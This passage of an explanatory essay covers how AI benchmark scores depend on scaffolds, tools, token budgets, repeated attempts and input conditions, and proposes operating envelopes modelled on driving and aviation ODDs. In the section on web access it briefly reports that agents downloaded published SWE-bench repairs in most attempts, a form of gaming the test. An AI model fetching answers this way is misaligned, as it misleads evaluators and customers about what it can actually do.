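Stray symbols greatly lower the small Llama model's score but have little effect on the stronger models. The stronger models have improved much less at handling damaged words. GPT-5 loses almost exactly as many points as Llama, though it starts from a higher score. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Opus 4.5's average loss on damaged words only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

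Two kinds of noise together usually did more harm than one. On one benchmark, some pairs lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by up to 45 per cent. A developer who tests typing errors and clutter separately may therefore overestimate how well a model will handle an email that contains both.

Missing information is harder to study because the right response is often to ask what the user means, as it is for the ambiguous requests in the phone test. In English, with three attempts, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 92 per cent of search tasks but only 41 per cent of ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 96 and 72 per cent, respectively. The tasks also differ in other ways, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference, but a customer whose staff write vague requests should expect a success rate much lower than the search score.

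### Recording the conditions

Testers can compare results like these only if they record the conditions of each test item. The Baidu team behind *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* has a scheme for doing so, which they applied to 16 benchmarks. They label each item with its background condition, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of answer. The background condition covers most of what an envelope needs to specify about inputs. For the lawyer with a badly scanned Polish document, a record might look like this:

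| Condition | Label |
|---|---|
| Language | Polish |
| Domain | Contract law |
| Source of the answer | The document, not the model's memory |
| Context scope | Evidence spread over many pages |
| Form | Continuous prose, not a table or dialogue |
| Noise | Scanning errors |
| Ambiguity | None in the question |

An envelope would also need figures, such as the number of pages and the share of misread words. Otherwise the lawyer can't tell whether "many pages" means 20 or 2,000.

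Labels also help testers diagnose failures. After further training, one of Baidu's models lost nearly half its score on a set of difficult reasoning problems. The labels for the form of the answer helped testers trace the drop to a training error. The error had stopped the model from learning where to end, so it often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Correcting the error raised the score from 25 to 66 per cent without any change to the training data.

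### Defects or boundaries?

That repair supports an objection to envelopes, which is that developers should treat a gap like this as a defect and fix it instead of declaring it. A company that writes "English only" may also feel excused from improving its model's Hindi, which would disadvantage several hundred million Hindi speakers.

But developers can declare a limit and still work to remove it. Driving companies do this, as Waymo did with snow, and passengers need to know the limits in the meantime. Hindi speakers likewise need to know a model's limits in Hindi today, even if its successor will serve them better. Publishing a Hindi success rate also puts more pressure on a developer than publishing an English score that doesn't show the problem.

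The objection is stronger for wording and typing errors. A customer can check a document's language and length before sending it, but can't know which of two equivalent sentences will make the model fail. A firm also can't promise that its staff will never mistype a word. An envelope that excluded wording that causes failures would be useless, because nobody could tell when they were outside it. Developers should instead include varied wording and ordinary typing errors when they measure the success rate inside the envelope, so that the resulting failures lower the published figure.

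## How much does success depend on tools, effort and software?

Testing a language model requires a program to send it the task, pass on the results of any tools, and determine when to stop. This program is called a scaffold, though many engineers say "harness". A score therefore describes the model together with its scaffold, its tools, its budget of tokens or time, the number of attempts and any help from people.

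The software around a model, called a scaffold, can greatly affect its score, though headlines usually credit the model alone. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. That gap of 9.5 points is large, since researchers often report a rise of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance in models. Testers can measure how much each part of the setup matters by keeping the model fixed and changing one part at a time.

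### The same model in different scaffolds

The choice of scaffold seems to matter less for newer models than it did in early comparisons. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent of a set of software repairs, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, even though it combines results from two models.

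Many such comparisons are weak because the testers ran each combination only once. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same setup gives different results each time. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used repeat runs as a baseline. They ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. They then counted how many of the 45 hardest tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs.

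| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 per cent |
| The scaffold | 13 per cent |
| The model | 26 per cent |

Switching scaffolds changed about as many task results as rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the seven models, solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. A test of 45 tasks can miss a fairly big effect, but four of the models also ran on a set of 445 tasks. On that set, eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds ruled out a difference of more than five points.

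The exceptions came from particular pairings of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reached its maximum length. Thirty-four attempts in OpenCode ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Yet with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold's effect on one model will hold for another.

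METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports the same conclusion. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, and with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5. Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon than METR's scaffolds. When METR resampled the results for Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

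*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks and measured how much each factor explained the variation between success and failure. The task accounted for 32 per cent of the variation, the model for 2.7 per cent and the scaffold for 0.3 per cent. A wider mix of models would raise the model's share, but it would probably still be much smaller than the task's.

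All of this evidence is about programming, and scaffolds may matter more elsewhere. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models on office work in five scaffolds, under two settings. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was typically 8.6 points, and Qwen3.6-plus ranged from 53.6 to 69.0 per cent. Some of this must be chance, because the best and worst of five scores will differ even if the scaffolds are equally good, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap for Qwen3.6-plus.

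Small tests can't separate the effect of a scaffold from random variation. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 27 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, so 27 points was a difference of four tasks, and scores varied randomly by about two tasks between runs.

The choice of scaffold can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings from different scaffolds agree. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests agents on websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, and agreement could be as high as 0.58. Still, a firm choosing a model for web tasks shouldn't rely on a ranking made with a scaffold it won't use.

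Scaffolds have a clearer effect on cost and token use than on success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success from the more expensive scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task, while success rates stayed within 8 points of each other. A token limit that is more than enough in one scaffold may therefore be too low to finish the same task in another.

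### Taking tools away

Removing a tool matters little if another can do the same job. Liu and Han tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools and, separately, without the command line. Claude Opus 5's score changed by at most one task in each test, presumably because a model can edit files with either.

They also switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the other scaffolds. Eleven points is five of the 45 tasks, so this is only weak evidence that the effect of reasoning depends on the scaffold.

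Web access had a far bigger effect. SWE-bench Verified uses real repairs, so the correct answers are publicly available on GitHub. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71 per cent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the network. If they had kept those runs, the scores would have measured how well a model finds an existing repair, which is useless to a firm whose private code has no published repairs.

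### Larger budgets

A model sometimes scores low only because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than testers usually allow, and let each model submit answers repeatedly (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). These are the average gains from the usual budget to the larger one, using the top of the usual range where practice varies.

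| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

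The last column is easy to misread because the budgets grew by different amounts. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold, while TerminalBench's grew by little more than a third. TerminalBench scores were still rising at the limit for all six models, so a larger budget might have raised them further. HealthBench is the one benchmark where a much larger budget, over 600 times the original, added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

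On software tasks, raising an already generous token budget seems to add little. When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but by less and less.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that testers should report success as a curve against the budget. They also separate reach from reliability, which a single score combines. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts, and reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks. Newer models improved on both in nearly every benchmark. Reach describes what a model can do, but a customer who has to depend on the model also needs to know its reliability.

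### One success in five, or five in five

Repeated attempts can make the same model look excellent or hopeless. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. In k attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the chance that every attempt succeeds is

p^k.

If a model has a 30 per cent chance of success on each of five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent.

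| Success on one attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 83 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | Over 99.99 per cent | 59 per cent |

A developer could truthfully put any figure from the first row in an announcement. The 83 per cent figure is relevant to a job where a wrong answer does no harm and software can identify the right one. For an assistant that pays invoices every day, the last column is more relevant.

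Real attempts aren't independent in this way, because some tasks are too hard for the model. On two-hour software tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is also 50 per cent. Independent attempts at that rate would give it a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 3 per cent chance of succeeding all five times. With the actual split, the chances are about 66 and 34 per cent. Developers should therefore run repeated attempts and publish both figures, since neither can be calculated from the average success rate.

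Success over repeated attempts also depends on someone picking out the correct one. McFadyen and colleagues compared models that were told whether each submission was right with models that received only an acknowledgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because a model got credit if *any* of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a patient with no answer key would have been left with the worse answer.

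### What an ordinary user gets

The difference between the best performance testers can get from a model and what people get in normal use is often called the elicitation gap. Testers may set the reasoning effort to high, allow millions of tokens and keep the best of several attempts. This is right when they are testing for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker would do the same. Most users type one request, leave the settings alone and take the first reply.

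Automated tests can also understate how well a model performs when it works with a user. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, such as saving its changes to the project's records, although there was no user to accept. Codex and Claude Code are made for people who check in on the work, and a programmer who spots a mistake halfway through gives the model help that it doesn't get in an automated test.

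Companies also supplement the model with outside information and app features. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, OpenAI arranged to get voting and registration information from the organisation Democracy Works, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. ChatGPT also searches the web. Anthropic used Democracy Works too, and put banners in its app. According to Anthropic's own count in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about one in 200 American conversations in the app concerned elections or voting.

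A test of seven AI products that autumn shows how such additions complicate a claim. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the research, which the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. The researchers took common questions from Google's search suggestions and put them to the products word for word, making little effort to elicit better answers. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers on how to vote stated at least one fact that was wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have led a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. The first figure is an average across products whose results differed widely. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

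Gardner names the products but does not specify how the researchers accessed them. Claude, for example, is available in Anthropic's own app and through a developer interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model without going through the app.

What a voter sees can depend on whether they use Claude through the app or through a product built on the developer interface. The app can show a banner beside a wrong answer, and a tester who grades only the text will miss it. If a local newspaper built a voting guide on the developer interface, its readers would get whatever safeguards the newspaper had added. A published error rate should therefore specify which product it applies to, because "Claude" could mean either.

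### Do tools belong to the ability or to its conditions?

Morris and colleagues left open whether tools should count when testers compare an AI system with people. The answer can move a system up or down a level on their scale. For example, a hypothetical legal research model might rate as Competent (50th percentile) under one answer and Expert (90th percentile) under the other.

| Who may search the web | Model's percentile | Level |
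|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55th | Competent |
| Only the model | 93rd | Expert |
| The model and the lawyers | 45th | Emerging |

Search improves the model's research, but the model gets its lowest rating in the last row because search helps the lawyers even more.

People who count tools as part of a model's ability can point out that nobody judges an accountant without a calculator, and that nobody buys a model without tools. One reason to treat tools as operating conditions instead is that they can break, change or disappear while the model stays the same. Another is that a tool can supply the answer itself, as when models downloaded their repairs from GitHub. The choice depends largely on whether the user will have the tool and whether it will help as much on the user's own tasks.

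*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends that testers who want to judge a model run it in several scaffolds and report how much their conclusions change. Testers who want to judge a product can treat its scaffold as part of what they measure. The 2026 announcement "GPT-6 Astra has reached AGI" specifies a model but no scaffold, so the claim should hold in any reasonable scaffold, which is much harder to show than success in the developer's own.

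The driving standard suggests a way to divide up a product's tools. A car's cameras are part of the vehicle, but the Detroit ODD lists a cellular connection as a condition because somebody else has to supply it. By the same logic, a search tool that comes with an AI product is part of the system, while access to the open web is a condition to list in the envelope. A bank that blocks outside websites would then know that a score achieved with web search doesn't apply to its staff.

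## What would a written envelope for a general-purpose model contain?

An envelope for a general-purpose model needs entries for tasks, languages, tools, time horizons and input conditions, because each of these can change how often the model succeeds. Somebody still has to decide how to word the entries and how much testing they need. Safety engineers have proposed an ODD for general-purpose models, and aviation engineers have worked out how to define and test an ODD for AI components in aircraft. Neither group was trying to support capability claims, so only part of their work applies here.

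### An ODD for assessing risk

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security company Trail of Bits, contains the fullest proposal. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model as a whole, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation regulators avoid a similar problem by certifying particular aircraft designs, and they have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, based on an ODD with five categories.

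| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people will use the system | Law, health, journalism |
| Users and agents | Everyone who builds, runs, uses or is affected by the system | End users, people who label training data, staff who check the output |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise or spread | Sensors, training data, the model, the interface |
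| Protected characteristics | Traits that could expose people to unfair treatment | Age, disability, language, religion |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose | Data, computing power, money |

An assessor picks one application, works through combinations of the other categories and writes down the hazards. The assessor then ranks the hazards by multiplying each one's severity by its probability. The developer adds safeguards, and the assessor repeats the scoring until the remaining risk is acceptable. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probabilities, which is the hardest step when assessing a language model.

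This ODD is for risk assessment, and a developer could fill in every category without stating how well the model performs any task. It lists language as a possible ground for discrimination, although language also affects the success rate. It lists tools among the assets to protect, and it includes no time horizon.

An envelope could still borrow the users category. Khlaaf lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", because a company that promises human oversight may not have decided what the person will do. An 80 per cent success rate is tolerable if a programmer reads every change, but could be disastrous if the changes go straight to customers.

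Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, also extend the ODD from driving to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. They want developers to write down restrictions on use, which an envelope would also need.

### One large statement or many small ones

In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, call it "practically impossible" to construct a counterpart to the ODD for general-purpose models, because that would require a systematic description of every possible input. They recommend testing each application that uses such a model against its own requirements.

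Mock and colleagues are probably right about the whole range of inputs, but a capability claim doesn't have to cover all of it. The Detroit ODD describes one district, and leaving out the rest of Michigan isn't considered a flaw. In practice, their position is also close to Khlaaf's, since both want an assessment for each use.

A developer could divide the work even more finely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose dividing a vehicle's conditions into "micro-ODDs", a term they take from earlier work. Each micro-ODD has its own backup guard, a simple, well-tested mechanism that steps in when the AI makes a dangerous mistake. In traffic, the guard might be a forward radar that triggers the emergency brake. On a highway, cameras with a longer range could slow the car earlier and more gently. This requires a reliable detector to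 recognise which micro-ODD the car is in.

Bloomfield and Rushby designed this for vehicles and similar machines, and they consider the hazards of general-purpose models much harder to list. But giving each set of conditions its own check would also suit office work. Automated tests can catch many mistakes in a program, and a database can confirm that a cited court case exists, but neither helps with a marketing plan. A developer could therefore write a small envelope for each kind of work and state in each how a customer can check the result.

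The developer also has to decide what counts as a kind of work. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and moral reasoning, and divides them into 91 subskills. Such a list helps find gaps in the evidence. When Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 research papers on language models, 22 per cent directly studied language understanding and 21 per cent studied reasoning, but six of the abilities each appeared in fewer than 2 per cent. But customers buy help with invoices or software and may not know which subskills these require. The task entry should therefore name jobs, and testers can use the list of abilities to choose varied examples of each.

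### What aviation adds

Aviation engineers define an ODD by measurable quantities. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues sort these into environmental parameters such as wind, operational parameters such as altitude and speed, and system health parameters. The last group covers whether a function must keep working after a sensor or another part fails. A model's envelope could likewise state whether the model must keep working if a tool fails, such as a search tool that stops responding halfway through a job.

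Their main example is a learned component that helps an aircraft take off. Its ODD allows speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too little data to train a model for take-offs below sea level, so they limit the model to sea level and above and leave the rest to the software around it. An AI product's operating conditions can likewise be broader than its model's. For example, a product might accept scanned contracts because separate software turns the scans into text before the model reads them.

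Kaakai and colleagues also use the term "novelty" for data that meet every stated limit but should have been outside the ODD, because the ODD is missing a parameter. Suppose a coding model's envelope covers Python projects of a certain size. A customer's project meets both conditions, but it relies on a private framework that appears in no public code, and the model keeps failing. The developer should then look for what the failed projects have in common and add a limit on it to the envelope.

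These methods need an expert who can write down the limits in advance. With general-purpose models, people mostly discover the limits after training, so it would help to be able to work backwards from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this for aircraft at the German Aerospace Center. They treat each recorded condition as an anchor and surround it with a kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. For any new condition x, they combine the values of all N kernels:

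α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If only two anchors are near enough to matter, and their kernels have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues use held-out recordings to set that threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of them, such as 10 per cent.

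They tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system whose real ODD they knew. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But it identified only 59 per cent of the conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal one. It missed the rest because the recordings did not cover them, which is an error on the side of caution.

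Christensen and colleagues warn that their method shows where data are dense, which may differ from where the system is safe. Millions of logged requests to a chat assistant would likewise show what people ask for, including things the model does badly. The method also needs continuous quantities. An altitude of 30,000 feet is closer to 31,000 than to 10,000, but there is no obvious distance between Polish and Hindi. The method could help set limits on the length of a document or a job if somebody first marked which attempts had succeeded.

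### Model cards and reporting standards

Model cards are the closest thing to an envelope that AI developers already publish, but they vary greatly in how much they disclose about the tests behind their results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist to make this reporting more consistent, starting with tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under the checklist, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards that were switched on, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. If testers compared the model with people, the report should also describe those people.

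For example, when OpenAI evaluated its o3 model on a published test about laboratory protocols, it changed the questions from multiple choice to open answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers had to know about the change to compare the score with earlier ones.

Other groups have proposed similar formats, including *EvalCards* (2025). The VERSIO-AI checklist in *Frontier Lag* (2026) is for academic tests of ready-made models and covers conditions including the date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompts and sampling settings.

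Few published results come close to these standards. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent about half the time.

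Reuel and colleagues also trace each headline score to the exact test behind it. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Someone who read only the headline could reasonably assume the score covered the entire benchmark.

Even a perfect report of this kind describes only the conditions of one test, whereas an envelope states the range of conditions in which the developer stands by the claim. If a report records that a model had 8 million tokens for each task, a customer still doesn't know whether the model could do the tasks with 4 million. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A good report therefore belongs in the envelope as evidence, but the developer still has to add the limits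 on the claim.

### A specimen envelope

Here is what an envelope might look like for Heron 2, an invented coding model.

| Entry | Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Fixing reported bugs, adding small features and writing tests, all in existing software |
| System | Version of 2 November 2026 in the developer's own scaffold, with up to 5 million tokens per task |
| Users | Professional programmers, who review every change before using it |
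| Programming languages | Python, Java and TypeScript |
| Languages of instructions | English and German |
| Tools | Command line, file editing and the project's own tests; no web access |
| Time horizon | Tasks that take a skilled programmer who is new to the project between 5 minutes and 2 hours |
| Input conditions | Written requests that state the desired result, with ordinary typing errors; up to 500,000 lines of existing code |
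| Success rate | At least 80 per cent on a single attempt, for every combination of task, programming language and language of instructions |
| Meaning of success | An independent programmer would accept the change without editing it |
| Evidence | 200 new tasks from private projects for each of the 18 combinations, with lengths spread evenly over the range; the lowest score was 88 per cent |
| Tested and excluded | Visual design of web pages (41 per cent success); vague requests (52 per cent) |
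| Not tested | All other languages, tools and kinds of work; projects without automated tests |

The last two rows deal with a weakness in the Detroit example, which left readers to guess about hail. A customer who writes in Polish can see that nobody has tested Heron in Polish, so it might do well or badly, while one who wants web pages designed can see that Heron usually fails at that task.

The lowest score was 88 per cent, but the developer promises only 80 because a score from 200 tasks is partly luck. With 18 combinations, one could easily score a few points above its true rate. If the lowest score is 88 per cent, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that all 18 true rates are above 80.

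The envelope's success rate is still an average over tasks of different lengths, about half of which take more than an hour. If Heron succeeded on 98 per cent of the shorter tasks and 78 per cent of the longer ones, its average would be about 88 per cent, but a firm that gave it only longer tasks would get 78 per cent, less than the promised 80. The developer could fix this by publishing a separate rate for each range of lengths, but would have to run more tests.

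Testing Heron on the 18 combinations takes 3,600 tasks, and a programmer has to judge every result. At half an hour each, that is 1,800 hours, or about a year's work for one person. A developer could manage this for three kinds of programming task, but a general-purpose model has many more uses.

### 944,000 runs

Suppose a developer wants a capability claim to cover 20 task families in ten languages, with four tool settings, five task lengths and four input conditions. That makes 16,000 combinations, or cells. For each cell, the developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that the model succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.

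Showing this takes the fewest runs when every run succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 95 per cent would succeed n times in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. Each cell therefore needs 59 straight successes, and the 16,000 cells together need 16,000 × 59 = 944,000 runs.

Even this is optimistic, because a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time in every cell would get 59 straight successes in only about 55 per cent of them. The developer would have to retest thousands of good cells. The usual remedy is to allow one failure in 93 runs, a test this model would pass in about 76 per cent of cells. About one in 20 cells with a true success rate just under 95 per cent would also pass either test by luck. Being 95 per cent confident about all 16,000 cells at once would take 248 straight successes in each, or nearly 4 million runs.

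The number of tasks people have to write is more manageable. Each cell needs 59 different tasks, because repeating one task 59 times would show only that the model can do that task. But testers can reuse a task across cells by translating it into all ten languages, running it with each tool setting and adding typing errors by computer. They would then need 59 original tasks for each family and length, or 5,900 in total. That is about 26 times the 228 in METR's January set, so writing them would be expensive but possible. Someone would still have to check the translations and judge 944,000 results.

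Aviation engineers face the same multiplication, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects test data to cover the whole ODD of a learned component. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to make this practical for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They divided its five variables into ranges, which gave 55.3 million cells. They cut these to 192,000 by leaving out the system's previous advice and the vertical speed of the other aircraft, which flew level in all their scenarios.

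They then removed cells in which a collision was physically impossible or the aircraft were moving apart. The aircraft in the study could climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, so with ten seconds left before the two aircraft met, it could change height by only about 533 feet. A vertical gap of up to 100 feet counted as a near miss, so the testers could ignore any aircraft more than 633 feet above or below. Steps like this left 76,416 cells. Nearly 2 million existing records covered only 2.62 per cent of them.

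This standard is also much weaker than 59 straight successes, because Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once a single record falls inside it, even if the system gave the wrong advice there. They say clearly that coverage shows only that testers have tried a region. By that standard, 16,000 runs would cover every cell of the general-purpose model, including those where it failed.

Developers of language models also can't use physical laws to rule out cells, as developers of automated driving can. They can drop a few cells that make no sense, such as web research without web access, but a document in any language can be any length. Every other way to reduce the number of test runs depends on assumptions about the untested cells.

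### Testing pairs of conditions

Software engineers often choose tests so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. In this example, testers must try every task family in every language, which takes at least 200 cells. They can vary the tools, lengths and input conditions across those cells so that all the other pairs occur too. At 59 runs per cell, the total falls from 944,000 runs to 11,800.

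This works if every serious weakness shows up whenever one or two conditions are present. If the model can't read scanned Hindi, at least one of the 200 cells will reveal it. But a weakness may appear only when three conditions occur together. There are 1,000 combinations of task family, language and length, and the 200 cells contain only a fifth of them. The lawyer with a long, badly scanned document in Polish could easily have a combination that nobody tested. Covering every set of three conditions would take at least 1,000 cells, or 59,000 runs.

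Small handicaps can also add up even when the model has no special weakness. Suppose that a difficult language, a long document and a poor scan each multiply the success rate by 0.98. Any two leave it at about 96 per cent, which meets the target, but all three lower it to about 94. Stefani and colleagues insist on covering full combinations because testing parameters separately can miss such gaps.

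### Sampling from real use

A developer could instead draw tasks at random from the work that customers send. Then, regardless of the number of cells, 59 straight successes would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model succeeds on at least 95 per cent of that work.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes completeness (the data span the combinations in an ODD) from representativeness (the data follow the ODD's expected distribution). A random sample is representative but may be far from complete. If 1 per cent of requests are in Hindi and the model fails at all of them, a random sample of 59 requests has a 55 per cent chance of including none in Hindi. The claim of 95 per cent could still be true, but it would be useless to a Hindi speaker. Testing 59 requests in each of the ten languages, 590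 in total, would reveal this failure but could still miss a rare kind of task.

Sampling also assumes that future work will resemble past work. People stop sending a model the jobs it does badly, so its logs make it look more reliable than it would be for a new customer. They also try longer jobs when a better model comes out. Real requests rarely come with a correct answer to check against, so somebody has to judge the results.

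Bloomfield and Rushby think that statistically valid testing could give adequate assurance for uses that need only modest confidence, if its assumptions about the environment hold. They think the usual AI benchmarks don't meet this standard. Benchmark questions are seldom a random sample of the work that anyone does.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

The most ambitious way to save runs is to predict results in untested cells. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales, each starting at 0 for no demand. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

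As in Burden and colleagues' method, a language model assigns the ratings, and a model's level on each scale is the point at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its level on the second scale is only 2 and the question requires 4. Zhou and colleagues estimate the probability of success by training a small program on the ratings and the model's past results.

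They tried this with 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate models. The middle column shows the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | Chance of ranking a success above a failure | Gap in success rate |
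|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

These are good results for a program that uses only 19 numbers per question. On new tasks and benchmarks, it did better than a language model that Zhou and colleagues had trained on the full text of the questions. A developer could use the program's predictions to estimate success in thousands of cells after testing only a few hundred. *Scales++* (2025) uses similar scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

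The method assumes that the scales capture whatever makes a model fail, but they omit many conditions that matter for an envelope, including the language of a request, the available tools and typing errors. The benchmarks also contained few tasks in which a model works as an agent, so the results provide little evidence about jobs that last several hours. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is now very old.

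Predictions are weakest on kinds of work that differ from the training questions, which is where a developer needs them most. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard questions, and expect broader data to reduce it. For now, a gap of 4 points is too large to support a claim of 95 per cent, because a model with a true rate of 91 per cent would fail nearly twice as often as claimed.

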